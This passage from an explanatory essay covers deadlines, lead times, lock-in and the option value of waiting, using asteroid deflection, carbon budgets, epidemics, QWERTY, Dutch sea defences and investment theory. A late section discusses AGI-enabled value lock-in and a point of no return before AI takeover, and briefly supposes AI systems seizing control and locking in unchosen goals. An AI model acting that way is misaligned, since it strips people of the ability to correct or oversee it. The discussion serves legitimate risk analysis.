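| Half the line | March 2029 | October 2029 | May 2030 |
| A tenth of the line | December 2030 | June 2031 | September 2031 |

The lightest version of the asteroid would break apart under a full deflection even in November 2028, because it could withstand a velocity change of only 0.18 centimetres per second. A nuclear device can usually push an asteroid either way, so it never has to move the asteroid more than half the length of the line. An impactor can usually only slow the asteroid down, so it may have to move it the full length.

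The launch dates were even tighter. Chemical rockets could deliver a large enough nuclear payload only if they launched in October or November 2028, and an alternative with solar-electric engines had to launch in early December. A spacecraft of this kind typically takes at least five years to build, so work would have had to start by late 2023, about a year before astronomers discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024.

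Impactors had to launch by July 2028. For the median mass, one or two weighing under twenty kilograms each would have been enough, but after October deflection would have taken dozens. The small size also made planning difficult, because a planner who did not know the asteroid's mass to within a factor of ten could not choose an impactor heavy enough to deflect it but light enough not to break it. A scouting mission could have measured the mass, but there was no time to fly one first. Barbee and colleagues concluded that deflection of either kind was impractical.

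The remaining option was to destroy the asteroid. Their rule of thumb for this was a push of at least ten times the escape velocity, or 34 centimetres per second for the median mass, which would scatter it in pieces no more than ten metres across. That is a hundred times the safe limit for a deflection. A push between those two limits might break the asteroid without scattering it.

Destruction does not require more force as time passes, provided the pieces have time to disperse. Barbee and colleagues allowed three months for that. Destruction therefore stayed possible long after deflection had become impractical. Suitable launch dates ran from April 2030 to April 2032 for impactors, and from late 2029 to late 2031 for nuclear devices.

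Within those periods, a later launch was sometimes better. An impactor launched in April 2030 could have destroyed an asteroid up to 78 metres across. That limit fell to 61 metres for the best launch around January 2031, then rose to 81 metres for a launch in April 2032. The heaviest plausible version of 2024 YR4 was about 75 metres across, so the 2031 launch could not have destroyed it. The effort depends on where the asteroid and the Earth are in their orbits as well as on the time left. The 2032 launch was the most powerful, but there would have been no second chance if it failed.

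It is less certain how far to rely on destroying the asteroid. In 2010 the National Research Council's committee declined to recommend it, because several large fragments might do more harm than one asteroid. Barbee and colleagues were more confident, partly because 2024 YR4 is small, but they described their threshold as provisional and their nuclear model as a rough approximation.

Nobody had to choose, because observations in February 2026 ruled out an impact between asteroid 2024 YR4 and the Moon. Most people had expected the asteroid to stay out of sight until 2028, but ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* explains that the Webb space telescope had two brief chances to see it that month. A mission begun in 2025 to protect the Moon would have proved unnecessary, so the extra effort caused by delay has to be weighed against the value of the information gained by waiting.

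### When the effort jumps

For some asteroids, the required push barely changes for years and then rises sharply. This happened in the old calculations for Apophis, which could hit the Earth in 2036 only if it passed through a keyhole in 2029. *Threat Mitigation*, a 2006 paper on the gravity tractor, put the push required before 2020 at as little as 0.00005 centimetres per second. After the 2029 flyby, it would have been about 5 centimetres per second, 100,000 times as much.

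The effort required jumps after the 2029 flyby because the encounter turns a gap of a few kilometres between two possible paths into a very large one. A gravity tractor could have deflected the asteroid enough before the flyby, but not afterwards.

### Spending a fixed budget

Warming depends mainly on the total amount of carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. Each temperature limit therefore has a remaining *carbon budget*, the amount people can still emit without exceeding the limit. Delay in cutting emissions uses up this budget, which cannot easily be replaced.

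Suppose the budget equals twenty years of emissions at the present rate, E. The world emits E this year and then cuts its emissions by a fraction r every year. The total is

E + E(1 − r) + E(1 − r)² + … = E/r.

If emissions start at E a year and fall by a fixed fraction r each year, they add up to E/r. Limiting that total to 20E requires a cut of 5% a year. If emissions stay level for ten years first, only 10E is left and the required cut is 10% a year. After fifteen years of delay it is 20%, and after nineteen the world could emit for only one more year before stopping altogether. Most of the increase comes late. The first five years of delay raise the yearly cut from 5% to 6.7%, while delaying from year ten to year fifteen doubles it.

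Delay also requires faster cuts when a plan reduces emissions by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. With a budget of 20E, emissions can fall in a straight line to zero over forty years. After ten years of delay, they have to reach zero in the next twenty years, and after fifteen years of delay, in the next ten.

The budgets are uncertain, but the main published estimates show which limits are still realistic. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, estimated in its *Global Carbon Budget 2025* that about 170 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide remained at the start of 2026 for an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, or four years of emissions at the 2025 rate. The budget was about twelve years for 1.7°C and twenty-five for 2°C. By the formula, the necessary cuts were about 25%, 8% and 4% a year. If emissions in 2026 are about the same as in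 2025, the cuts needed at the end of the year will be about 33%, 9% and 4% a year.

Global fossil emissions fell by about 5% in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the world economy, and they soon recovered. Cutting emissions by a third every year would go far beyond anything that has happened. A 4% annual cut is smaller than the 2020 drop, but the world would have to repeat it for decades, through lasting changes to energy and industry instead of by keeping people at home.

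Suppose governments could sustain emissions cuts of at most 8% a year. They would have to start while at least 12.5 years of emissions remained in the budget, so a twenty-year budget would allow them to wait 7.5 years. If they could sustain 16%, they could wait nearly fourteen. How fast governments can cut emissions, politically and technically, therefore matters as much as the size of the budget, and is much harder to measure.

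Partial action helps more here than the simple formula suggests, because it delays the deadline. If the world immediately halved its emissions and then did nothing else, a twenty-year carbon budget would last forty years. Once the budget for 1.5°C is used up, there is still one for 1.6°C, but cutting emissions can no longer limit warming to 1.5°C without large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air.

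### Keeping up with exponential growth

Containing an epidemic takes more work later because the number of cases grows. If cases double every three days, ten cases become 1,000 in about twenty days. Health workers could interview ten infected people, find everyone they had met and ask those contacts to stay at home, but few local health departments could do that for 1,000 new cases at once.

If cases start at N₀ and double every d days, a team that can handle C cases is overwhelmed after

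d × log₂(C/N₀) days.

If an outbreak starts with ten cases and doubles every three days, a contact-tracing team that can handle 200 cases has about thirteen days before cases exceed its capacity. A team twice the size has sixteen days, and one ten times the size has twenty-three. Doubling the team adds three days, however large it already is, whereas doubling an impactor's mass lets a planner strike with half as much time left, which can mean waiting years longer. Tracing also slows the spread while it works, so the real limit is less sharp than this calculation implies.

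Officials usually have less time than the case count suggests. If infections grow tenfold in ten days and take that long to appear in the figures, there are already about a hundred by the time officials learn of the first ten.

Measures that apply to everyone, such as closing schools and banning large gatherings, have to last longer if they start later. They do not become harder to organise as cases rise, and a rule that halves the contacts between people does so whether ten of them are infected or 1,000. But suppose cases grow from ten to 1,000 during a delay of twenty days. If strict rules then made cases halve every nine days, it would take about sixty days of restrictions to bring them back down to ten.

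Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) estimated the effect of a real delay in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*. They fitted a model of the virus's spread within and between US counties to reported cases and deaths up to 3 May 2020, then reran it with the same fall in transmission happening earlier. In the first version of the paper, a fall one week earlier prevented about 36,000 of some 65,000 deaths (55%) in the model, and a fall two weeks earlier prevented about 54,000 (83%).

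With a doubling time of three days, cases multiply by about five in a week, so acting a week earlier should prevent about 80% of them. The lower estimate is unsurprising because the epidemic was not growing that fast everywhere or for the whole period. The count also stops on 3 May, when most Americans had not yet caught the virus, so some of the deaths counted as prevented might only have been delayed.

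The model's weakest assumption is that people would have behaved the same way a week earlier. The researchers acknowledged that uncertainty, economic worries and slow administration make early action difficult, and that people may not follow rules before they feel at risk. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) used phone location records to compare visits to businesses in neighbouring places with different rules. Visits fell by about 60%, but legal restrictions explained only about 7 percentage points of that. Most people who stayed away seem to have done so by choice, and visits fell more where more people had died nearby. An order issued a week earlier, when fewer people had died, might therefore have reduced transmission less than the model assumes.

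## How earlier choices and events close off later options

A planner can lose an option well before its latest start date. A higher dike needs a wider base, so a town that allows houses right behind its dike loses the cheapest way to raise it, however slowly the sea rises. *Path dependence* means that earlier choices or events determine which later choices are possible or affordable. *Lock-in* is the extreme case, when a state is very hard or impossible to reverse.

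### How a small lead becomes permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (W. Brian Arthur, 1989) describes a market in which two technologies, A and B, both improve as more people adopt them. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses a technology and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

Suppose someone who prefers A gets a benefit of 10 + a from A and 8 + b from B, where a and b are the numbers of people who have already chosen each. Someone who prefers B gets 8 + a from A and 10 + b from B. At first everyone picks their favourite. But once A has three more users than B, even people who prefer B do better with A, because 8 + 3 is more than 10. Everyone then chooses A, so its lead keeps growing.

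Six people, three of each type, are enough to show how much the order matters:

| Preferences, in order of arrival | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, B, B, B | A, A, A, A, A, A | Locked in to A |
| B, B, B, A, A, A | B, B, B, B, B, B | Locked in to B |
| A, B, A, B, A, B | A, B, A, B, A, B | Still open |

*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats technology A's lead over its rival as a random walk that continues until one of them is k users ahead, which settles the contest. If A is x users ahead, it wins with probability (x + k)/2k. From a level start, the contest takes k² users on average to settle. Here k is 3, so a lead of one user gives A a two-thirds chance of winning, and a contest that starts level takes nine users on average. In *Path dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a version in which each new user adds only a tenth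 as much benefit. A technology then needs a lead of 21 users, which takes 441 users on average, so the choice stays open about fifty times as long.

While the contest between two technologies is still open, a small push can decide it. Afterwards, the subsidy needed to reverse the result grows with every new user of the leading technology. When A leads by three users, a subsidy of just over 1 is enough to win back the next person who prefers B, but when A leads by fifty, the subsidy must be more than 48. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, pointed out that this makes it hard for governments to keep both technologies in use, because a small subsidy to the loser has no effect and a large one can drive out the winner.

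Many competitions between technologies never lock in a single winner. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first, so other sources of electricity keep a share of the market. Two technologies can also coexist if the benefit of extra users levels off before either has a decisive lead.

### Whether lock-in does harm

In the example with six people, neither technology is better for everyone, so it is hard to call either result a mistake. Arthur's other example is more worrying. Everyone has the same preferences and gets 10 + 0.1a from technology A or 4 + 0.3b from technology B, where a and b are the numbers of people who have already adopted each. The first person chooses A, which makes A still more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. If 100 people adopt A, their benefits add up to 1,495, compared with 1,885 if they had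 all adopted B.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that people would accept this for long. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they argued that anyone who owned B and knew its prospects could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. With these numbers, subsidies totaling 63, spread over the first twenty people, would be enough to get B started, and the whole group would gain 390.

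Switching to B stops being worthwhile once about a fifth of the people have chosen. After twenty people have chosen A, the other eighty would get a total of 1,276 if they also chose A and 1,268 if they all chose B. At that point, B still looks far worse than A to each newcomer.

Liebowitz and Margolis separated three situations that people tend to confuse. The path taken may be as good as any other. It may turn out worse than an alternative, although nobody could have known that when the choice was made. Or somebody could have known of a better alternative and arranged it for less than it was worth, but nobody did. They thought that only this last, avoidable error challenges standard economics, and that it is rare because people can profit from correcting it.

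Puffert replied that lock-in is interesting largely because people choose before they know the payoffs. This seems right for someone planning against a deadline, because an unforeseeable mistake removes as many options as one that somebody should have foreseen.

Most of the argument over whether early choices close off later ones has been about typewriters. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the QWERTY keyboard to Christopher Sholes's attempts, from 1867, to stop the metal arms of his typewriter from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs without arms were appearing. Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its teachers happened to use QWERTY. Offices then bought the machines typists knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same keyboard. By the mid-1890s the industry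 was settling on QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

David identified three conditions that made this possible. The keyboard and the typist's skill had to match, each user made the system more valuable to others, and retraining was expensive. Makers of other typewriters could change their keyboards cheaply, so they switched to the layout typists already knew.

David's further claim, that QWERTY was the wrong standard, has held up badly. He cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a keyboard patented by August Dvorak in 1932 paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's design. Puffert agrees that the experiments were dubious, and reports that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis preferred put Dvorak's advantage at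 2% to 6%, while the design expert Donald Norman put it at about 10%. *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) describes QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY, as efficient solutions to the problems of their day. *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) calls QWERTY's inferiority a misconception.

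QWERTY is therefore good evidence that an early choice can last for more than a century, but not that it does much harm. Britain's coal wagons are better evidence of harm. British railways used very small wagons until the mid-twentieth century, although people were already complaining about them in 1915. Puffert cites research by Peter Scott, who estimated that larger wagons, with suitable track and terminals, would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. An earlier historian had defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited. The small wagons persisted because collieries owned many of them, the railways had to carry them or pay compensation, and replacing only a few would have saved almost nothing. They were replaced only after the government had nationalised coal and the railways.

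So the option of using larger wagons was closed for decades, until the ownership changed, even though it was affordable and the engineering was not difficult. Whether this was an avoidable error depends on what it would have cost to change the ownership sooner, which Scott did not estimate.

### Collingridge's dilemma

To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology. In *The social control of technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that they rarely do. As Ribeiro, Shapira and colleagues (2019) summarise the dilemma, a technology is easier to control early in its development, when information about its effects on society is lacking. By the time the effects are visible, people have built so much around the technology that it is hard to change.

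The dilemma gets worse the faster a technology spreads relative to how fast people learn about its effects. Suppose knowledge of the effects rises steadily from zero to 100% over twenty years, while the freedom to change the technology falls from 100% to zero. Between years eight and twelve, people have at least 40% of each. If the technology spreads twice as fast but its effects still take twenty years to understand, the freedom to change it drops below 40% in year six, two years before knowledge reaches that level, so people never have at least 40% of both. Real changes are less regular, and a technology with more users may reveal some of its effects sooner, though not those that take decades to develop.

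Collingridge did not expect much from better forecasting. He instead recommended decisions that people can reverse or correct later, so that they keep some control even after a technology has matured. He blamed much of the inflexibility of mature technologies on their scale, their long lead times, competition and entrenched interests.

Keeping options open can reduce the total benefit, as Arthur's second example shows. If a government split the 100 users evenly between the two technologies to keep both alive, the total benefit would be only 1,190, compared with 1,495 if everyone used A, the worse technology, because neither would have enough users to improve much. Keeping the choice open for twenty users and then committing would sacrifice far less benefit, but only if those twenty are enough to reveal which technology is better.

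The dilemma also overstates how closely ignorance and loss of control are tied to time. In 1915, British railway managers had the information they needed about their wagons but lacked the power to replace them, and a change in the law could have given them that power at any point. People may also disagree about where a technology should go even while they can still steer it, and Ribeiro and colleagues add a second dilemma, of "societal alignment", to Collingridge's. The original dilemma seems most useful as a warning that waiting for clear evidence of harm uses up the period in which correction is easy.

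### Closure by choice and by outside change

Climate adaptation researchers use the term *solution space* for the options open to a society at a given moment. It includes only what is technically possible, affordable, politically feasible and socially acceptable, so it is narrower than a list of everything that could be finished in time. Some of its limits are hard, meaning nobody can overcome them, while others are soft, such as a shortage of money or a law that parliament could repeal.

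A society can lose options through its own decisions, for example by building on land that it will need for a wider dike. It can also lose them because the world changes, as when the sea rises too fast for anyone to finish a barrier. A government can guard against the first kind of loss by checking what each decision will rule out before making it. To guard against the second, it has to watch for early signs of change and start sooner.

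Whether something counts as an earlier choice or an outside event depends on whose options are being considered. If a national government decides not to defend a stretch of coast, that is its own choice, but for a family living there it is an outside event. A local council may be somewhere in between, since it has some chance of persuading the government to reconsider. The same event can also leave one group with more options and another with fewer, as when a sea wall saves a harbour but deprives a beach further along of sand.

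### The Dutch coast

The Netherlands shows both kinds of closure. About a quarter of the country is below sea level and nearly 60% could flood. The government's long-term plan, the Delta Programme, allows for a sea-level rise of 0.35 to 1 metre by 2100. If Antarctica began to lose ice very quickly, the rise could be about 2 metres under high emissions. This scenario is unlikely and relies on a disputed theory of how ice cliffs collapse, but the Dutch can't ignore it because they design their defences against floods expected as rarely as once in 100,000 years.

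Sand is the flexible part of the defences, but this option could run out too if the sea rises fast enough. Contractors add about 12 million cubic metres to the coast each year, and the government can order more with about a year's notice. If the sea rose by 10 millimetres a year, instead of the roughly 2 measured so far, they would need three or four times as much. At 60 millimetres a year, which the extreme scenario reaches around the end of the century, they would need twenty times as much, or about 240 million cubic metres a year. Nobody knows whether the North Sea has that much usable sand, or whether the currents could spread it along the coast fast enough.

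The storm surge barriers have less room to adapt. They normally stand open so that ships can pass and the water behind them stays tidal, and they close when a storm raises the sea. The Eastern Scheldt barrier was designed to close about once a year. With a metre of sea-level rise and the same rules for closing, it would close 45 times a year, and with 1.3 metres it would almost never open. The Maeslant barrier, which protects Rotterdam, now closes about once every fifteen years. It would close three times a year after a rise of one metre and thirty times a year after 1.5 metres, which would block ships from the inner port for many weeks of the storm season.

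Suppose the government decides that the Maeslant barrier must be replaced once it has to close more than once a year. That would happen in about 2075 at the earliest under the Delta Programme's own scenarios, but in about 2060 under the extreme scenario. Planning and building a large coastal defence takes around thirty years, so work would have to start by 2045 in the first case and by 2030 in the second. In 2030 scientists will probably still not know which scenario the country is in, even though the new structure would have to last one or two centuries.

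Thirty years is a realistic figure for a storm surge barrier. Work on the Eastern Scheldt barrier ran from 1960 to 1986. St Petersburg began its barrier in 1978 and finished it in 2011, with a ten-year interruption. Venice flooded badly in 1966, but construction of its barrier did not start until 2003.

The government could put off replacing the Maeslant barrier by closing it only at higher water levels, but it would then have to raise the dikes upstream and accept more flooding outside them. If the sea were rising fast, this would not gain much time. A new barrier might itself soon have to close too often, in which case building a permanent dam with locks instead would make more sense. But with the rivers shut off from the sea, their water would have to be pumped out. The Rhine and the Meuse together carry about 2,500 cubic metres a second, while the large pumping station planned for the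 Afsluitdijk, the dam across the former Zuiderzee, would handle 400.

A fast rise in sea level also shortens the life of each defence. A defence built to cope with half a metre of rise might last 65 years in a mild scenario and only ten in an extreme one. If each defence lasts ten years and takes thirty to plan and build, three have to be in progress at any time. Less severe projections of Antarctic ice loss give lifetimes of 25 to 35 years after 2050, so one or two projects at a time would be enough.

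The rate of sea-level rise determines how fast these options close, but the Dutch can avoid closing others through their own choices. They can keep land free for wider dikes and build new structures on foundations large enough to support a taller structure later. Planners call the sequences of measures that remain open *adaptive pathways*. Faster sea-level rise would make some of these sequences pointless, because an intermediate measure would be out of date almost as soon as it was ready.

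### Lock-in on the scale of civilisation

People can eventually replace barriers and keyboards, but some writers on the long-term future think advanced AI could make certain choices permanent. *AGI and Lock-In*, a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, would make it technically possible to preserve a set of goals and pursue them for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

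Their argument starts from the reasons institutions change. Founders die, and their successors want other things or read the founding documents differently. Officials disobey, and rivals or disasters destroy the institution. AGI might remove most of these causes. An institution could store its goals digitally, along with AI systems that understand them, and consult exact copies of those systems whenever a dispute arose. It could staff itself with AIs that share the goals. If it also had overwhelming economic and military power, no human rival could overthrow it.

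Digital storage can preserve an institution's goals for a very long time. Suppose an institution keeps nine copies of its goals, each with an independent 1% chance of being corrupted in a given year, and restores them all every year to match the majority. It loses the original only if at least five copies are corrupted in the same year. The chance of that is about one in eighty million in any given year, or little more than 1% over a million years.

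That calculation assumes the copies fail independently. If they all run on the same software, and a fault in it has a one in a thousand chance each year of corrupting every copy at once, the institution has an even chance of losing its goals within about 700 years, however many copies it keeps. AI systems trained in the same way could also share a mistaken reading of the goals, and checking them against each other would not reveal the mistake.

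In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues more broadly against the view that little of what people do now, apart from preventing extinction, will have lasting effects. AGI-run institutions are one of his reasons. Others are that people or digital minds might live indefinitely, that they might be able to fix their own values or those of their successors, and that a single world government might face no outside competition. Groups that settled distant star systems early might also be able to hold them for good if defence turned out to be easier than attack. In these cases early events could have lasting effects even if nobody intended them to.

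There are good reasons to doubt that anything would last so long. An institution with a 1% chance of collapse each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk from all causes, including unforeseen ones, would have to stay below about one in 1.4 million. There is no evidence of such reliability in any human institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman can answer that past institutions depended on mortal people and had powerful rivals, so their record is weak evidence about institutions without those vulnerabilities. That is a fair answer to the historical evidence, but the claim still depends on untested engineering.

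Deliberate lock-in also depends on making AI systems reliably follow the goals they are given, which developers can't yet do. If developers never learn how, no group could use AI to fix its values permanently. Even then, AI systems that took control could lock in goals that nobody chose.

Liebowitz and Margolis's objection also applies here. When a bad arrangement does people great harm, they have a reason to undo it, and someone may find a way. Britain's wagons disappeared after the government changed who owned them. The government could do that because it had authority over the collieries and the railways. The objection is weakest for a world authority with no rivals, the situation that worries these writers most, because nobody would have authority over it and the people who would gain from a change might have no way to make it.

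It is easier to believe that an outcome will last than to know what to do about it now. In Arthur's first example, an observer can be sure that one technology will win without knowing which. Someone convinced that this century will fix the values of the next million years may likewise be unable to tell which present choices will matter.

### When the point of no return comes early

Some lost options can later be regained, but people trying to reduce the risk from AI could permanently lose the ability to reduce it significantly. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called this the point of no return and argued that they should plan around it, rather than around the day when AI systems seize power or any other obvious milestone. That point could come years before a takeover, for example if AI tools for persuasion damaged public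 debate so badly that warnings no longer had any effect.

The old calculations for Apophis had the same structure, with the deadline for a small push seven years before the possible collision. Arthur's model shows how such a point can pass unnoticed. In Puffert's version, with a decisive lead of 21 users, A might win when it has 231 users and B has 210. The contest still looks close then, because A has only 52% of the market. Every newcomer now chooses A, but it takes about 400 more to bring its share up to three quarters, so anyone who waits for A to look dominant before helping B will be far too late.

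A point of no return that comes before the visible event brings the deadline forward. Suppose the visible event is ten years away for the planner with six options, and the point of no return comes four years before it. The planner then has six years instead of ten. The seven-year option had to start a year ago instead of within the next three years, and the four-year option must start within two years instead of six.

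For Kokotajlo's argument, a loss of influence that lasted a decade, rather than millions of years, would be enough if the outcome were settled during that decade. The argument is very hard to test because nobody can observe a point of no return directly. People who wrongly think they have passed it may also give up while they could still do some good.

Influence may also fade gradually, and at different times for different people. Outside researchers might lose most of theirs when a company stops publishing its work or listening to critics. The company's own staff could still change its plans after that, and a government could still order it to stop. Using a single date for when everyone loses influence would hide the options that some people still have.

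## When waiting preserves options and when it loses them

Someone who fears a point of no return has a reason to act early. But some actions are also irreversible, and a person who waits may learn that the action was unnecessary. Whether to wait depends on what there is to learn, what would be lost by waiting, and whether the information will come in time to use it.

### The hidden cost of an irreversible decision

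Suppose a government is considering a road through a forest. In the first few years the road would bring a net benefit of 10, compared with keeping the forest. After that, it is equally likely to bring a benefit of 60, if traffic grows, or a loss of 40, if people come to value the forest more. The government will find out which after those first few years, but it cannot restore the forest after cutting it down.

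The government should wait, because it can then build the road if the later benefit turns out to be 60 and keep the forest otherwise. That plan is worth half of 60, or 30. Building now is worth 20, which is 10 now plus an average later benefit of 10. A simple calculation would also use that average for waiting, valuing it at 10 and wrongly favoring building now, because it leaves out the option to keep the forest.

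*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) both identified this effect. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

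The extra worth of waiting when information is on its way is called *quasi-option value*. If X is the later net benefit of building, it equals

E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0),

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. The left-hand term is the value of choosing after learning X, and the right-hand term is the value of choosing before. In the example, the difference is 30 − 10 = 20. It can never be negative, because a government that learns X can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, calls it a conditional value of information, since the government can use the information only if it has not yet built the road.

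The government should build immediately only if the road's benefit in the first period is more than 20. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the same rule for business investment: a firm should go ahead only when deferring the project would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

OECD guidance lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn as three conditions for quasi-option value. It also matters how the information arrives. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would arrive whether or not anyone built anything. If the government could learn about traffic only by opening a short stretch of road through a forest, it would learn nothing by leaving the whole forest alone, and it might do better to build that stretch first.

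### How much better than break-even

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to businesses in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Suppose a factory costs 1,000 to build and would earn 100 this year. From next year on, it will earn either 150 or 50 a year forever, both equally likely, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now gives an expected income worth 1,100 today, for an expected profit of 100.

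If the firm waits a year, it builds only if the factory will earn 150 a year. The income is then worth 1,650 and the profit is 650. This has a 50% chance of happening, and the profit comes a year later, so waiting is worth about 295 today. That is almost three times as much as building now, even though the firm gives up a year's income.

The usual rule is that the firm should build once the expected income is worth more than the factory costs, which happens when the factory would earn 91 a year. If next year's income can still rise or fall by half, Dixit and Pindyck's rule is to wait unless the factory would earn about 156 now, which would make the expected income worth 1.7 times the cost.

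Fisher argued that this option value and the quasi-option value of the environmental economists are the same thing. Both depend on being able to postpone a decision and learn in the meantime, but their numerical values can differ. In the road example, Dixit and Pindyck's measure compares waiting, worth 30, with the best plan that ignores new information, which is building now, worth 20. The option to wait is therefore worth 10, whereas the quasi-option value is 20. The two measures agree if a planner who ignored new information would have left the forest alone. In either case the government should wait.

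### When waiting does the permanent damage

In the road example, nothing irreversible happens while the government waits, but pollution builds up in the meantime. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two kinds of irreversibility. Money spent on cleaner equipment cannot be recovered if the pollution proves harmless, which favours waiting, but damage to an ecosystem may be permanent, which favours acting.

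Suppose a town can fit filters to its chimneys for 30. There is an even chance that the smoke is harmful enough to justify them, and the town will know in a year. If the smoke is harmful, a year of it does an amount of damage d that nobody can repair. Fitting the filters now costs 30. Waiting costs 30 + d if the smoke is harmful and nothing if it isn't, an average of 15 + d/2. The town should therefore wait if d is less than 30. In general, if the probability of harm is p and the equipment costs c, waiting is better when

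p × d < (1 − p) × c.

The town compares the damage it can expect during the delay with the money it can expect to save.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied the same tension for pollutants that accumulate, such as greenhouse gases. People may want to emit less now in case the damage is permanent, or to invest less in pollution control in case the equipment turns out to be a waste. According to Pindyck, an earlier model of Kolstad's showed that if pollution control had no irrecoverable costs, the faster people expected to learn about the damage, the less they should emit in the meantime. With irrecoverable costs, expecting to learn faster could justify emitting either more or less.

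Economists have also disputed how far the environmental half of the argument applies to the climate. Some had inferred from the work of the 1970s that the prospect of better information was a reason to cut emissions more now. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming does not meet the standard mathematical conditions for that conclusion, though they found another condition under which it holds. One difficulty is that a country can partly make up for emitting too much by emitting less later, whereas a government cannot undo the clearing of a forest. The irreversibility of emissions therefore matters only if people might later want to bring emissions below zero and be unable to.

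*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* defends the older view, reporting that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised but fails when people are very unwilling to let their consumption vary over time.

Pindyck's own model gives an idea of the sizes involved. The harm done by each tonne of pollution drifts up and down unpredictably, so people keep learning but never reach certainty. An ordinary cost-benefit test gives a level of harm at which stopping emissions becomes worthwhile. Pindyck multiplies that level by γ/(γ − 1). When the harm has no upward or downward trend,

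γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²),

where r is the discount rate and σ measures how much the harm varies from year to year. With a discount rate of 4% and yearly variation of 20%, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the harm is twice the ordinary level. With variation of 10%, it should wait until the harm is about 1.4 times that level.

Greater persistence of the pollutant lowers the ordinary level but does not change this factor. At the same discount rate, the threshold is a third lower for a pollutant that never decays than for one that decays by 2% a year.

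### When the answer comes too late

In Pindyck's basic model, emissions stop as soon as the government decides to stop them. But most responses to large dangers take years, so a government can learn the truth about a danger too late to act on it.

Suppose a threat has an even chance of being real, and will cost 100 if it is real and nobody has responded. Responding takes four years and costs 10, which the planner must commit at the start. Researchers will find out in year 3 whether the threat is real.

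If the deadline is year 8, the latest start date is year 4. The planner can wait for the answer and respond only if necessary, which costs 5 on average instead of 10. If the deadline is year 6, the latest start date is year 2, a year before the answer arrives. A planner who waits for it can no longer respond in time and has an expected cost of 50.

Suppose the planner can pay 2 for preparation, such as a finished design, that cuts the response to three years. With a deadline in year 6, the latest start date moves to year 3, just in time to use the answer. The expected cost is 2 for the preparation plus 5 for the response, or 7.

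| Plan | Deadline in year 8 | Deadline in year 6 | Deadline in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the response now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait for the answer | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Prepare, then wait for the answer | 7 | 7 | 52 |

Preparation adds nothing if the planner would have had enough time without it, and it leaves the planner worse off if the answer still comes too late. Between these two cases, preparing can be a good choice even for planners who disagree about the danger. In the example, with a deadline in year 6, preparing and then waiting is the cheapest plan if the threat's probability is between about 2% and 80%. Doing nothing is cheaper below that range, and starting immediately is cheaper above it.

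The general rule is that information has option value for a response only if it arrives before the latest start date. If the information comes at time I, then

I ≤ D − L,

where D is the deadline and L the lead time. The observations that cleared asteroid 2024 YR4 came early enough to spare governments a mission to destroy it. Ord's warning against waiting for certainty about AI amounts to a prediction that the answer will come after the latest start date of most useful work.

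PIK, a climate research institute in Potsdam, gives the example of an analyst choosing coastal defences who knows that a study of local sea-level rise will be ready in two years. The analyst should take the study into account and favour options that leave room to switch. By the rule above, waiting for the study has option value for a dike that could safely start in three years, but not for a barrier that has to start next year, before the results are ready.

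The planner also does not have to keep waiting for the answer. If the deadline is year 8 and the researchers miss their date in year 3, the planner can start in year 4 without the answer and pay 10. The loss of 50 comes from insisting on an answer before starting.

Waiting until the latest start date is safe only if the planner knows the lead time. Suppose the response has an even chance of taking six years instead of four. If the deadline is in year 8, a planner who waits until year 3 and finds that the threat is real has an even chance of finishing too late. The expected cost of waiting rises from 5 to 30, while starting now still costs 10.

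Being able to stop partway also helps. If the planner pays for the response at a steady 2.5 a year, they can start in year 2 and cancel in year 3 if the threat is not real. With a deadline in year 6, this costs 6.25 on average, slightly less than preparing and waiting. The planner no longer has to choose between acting and learning, because most of the money is still unspent when they find out whether the threat is real.

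### Investment lags

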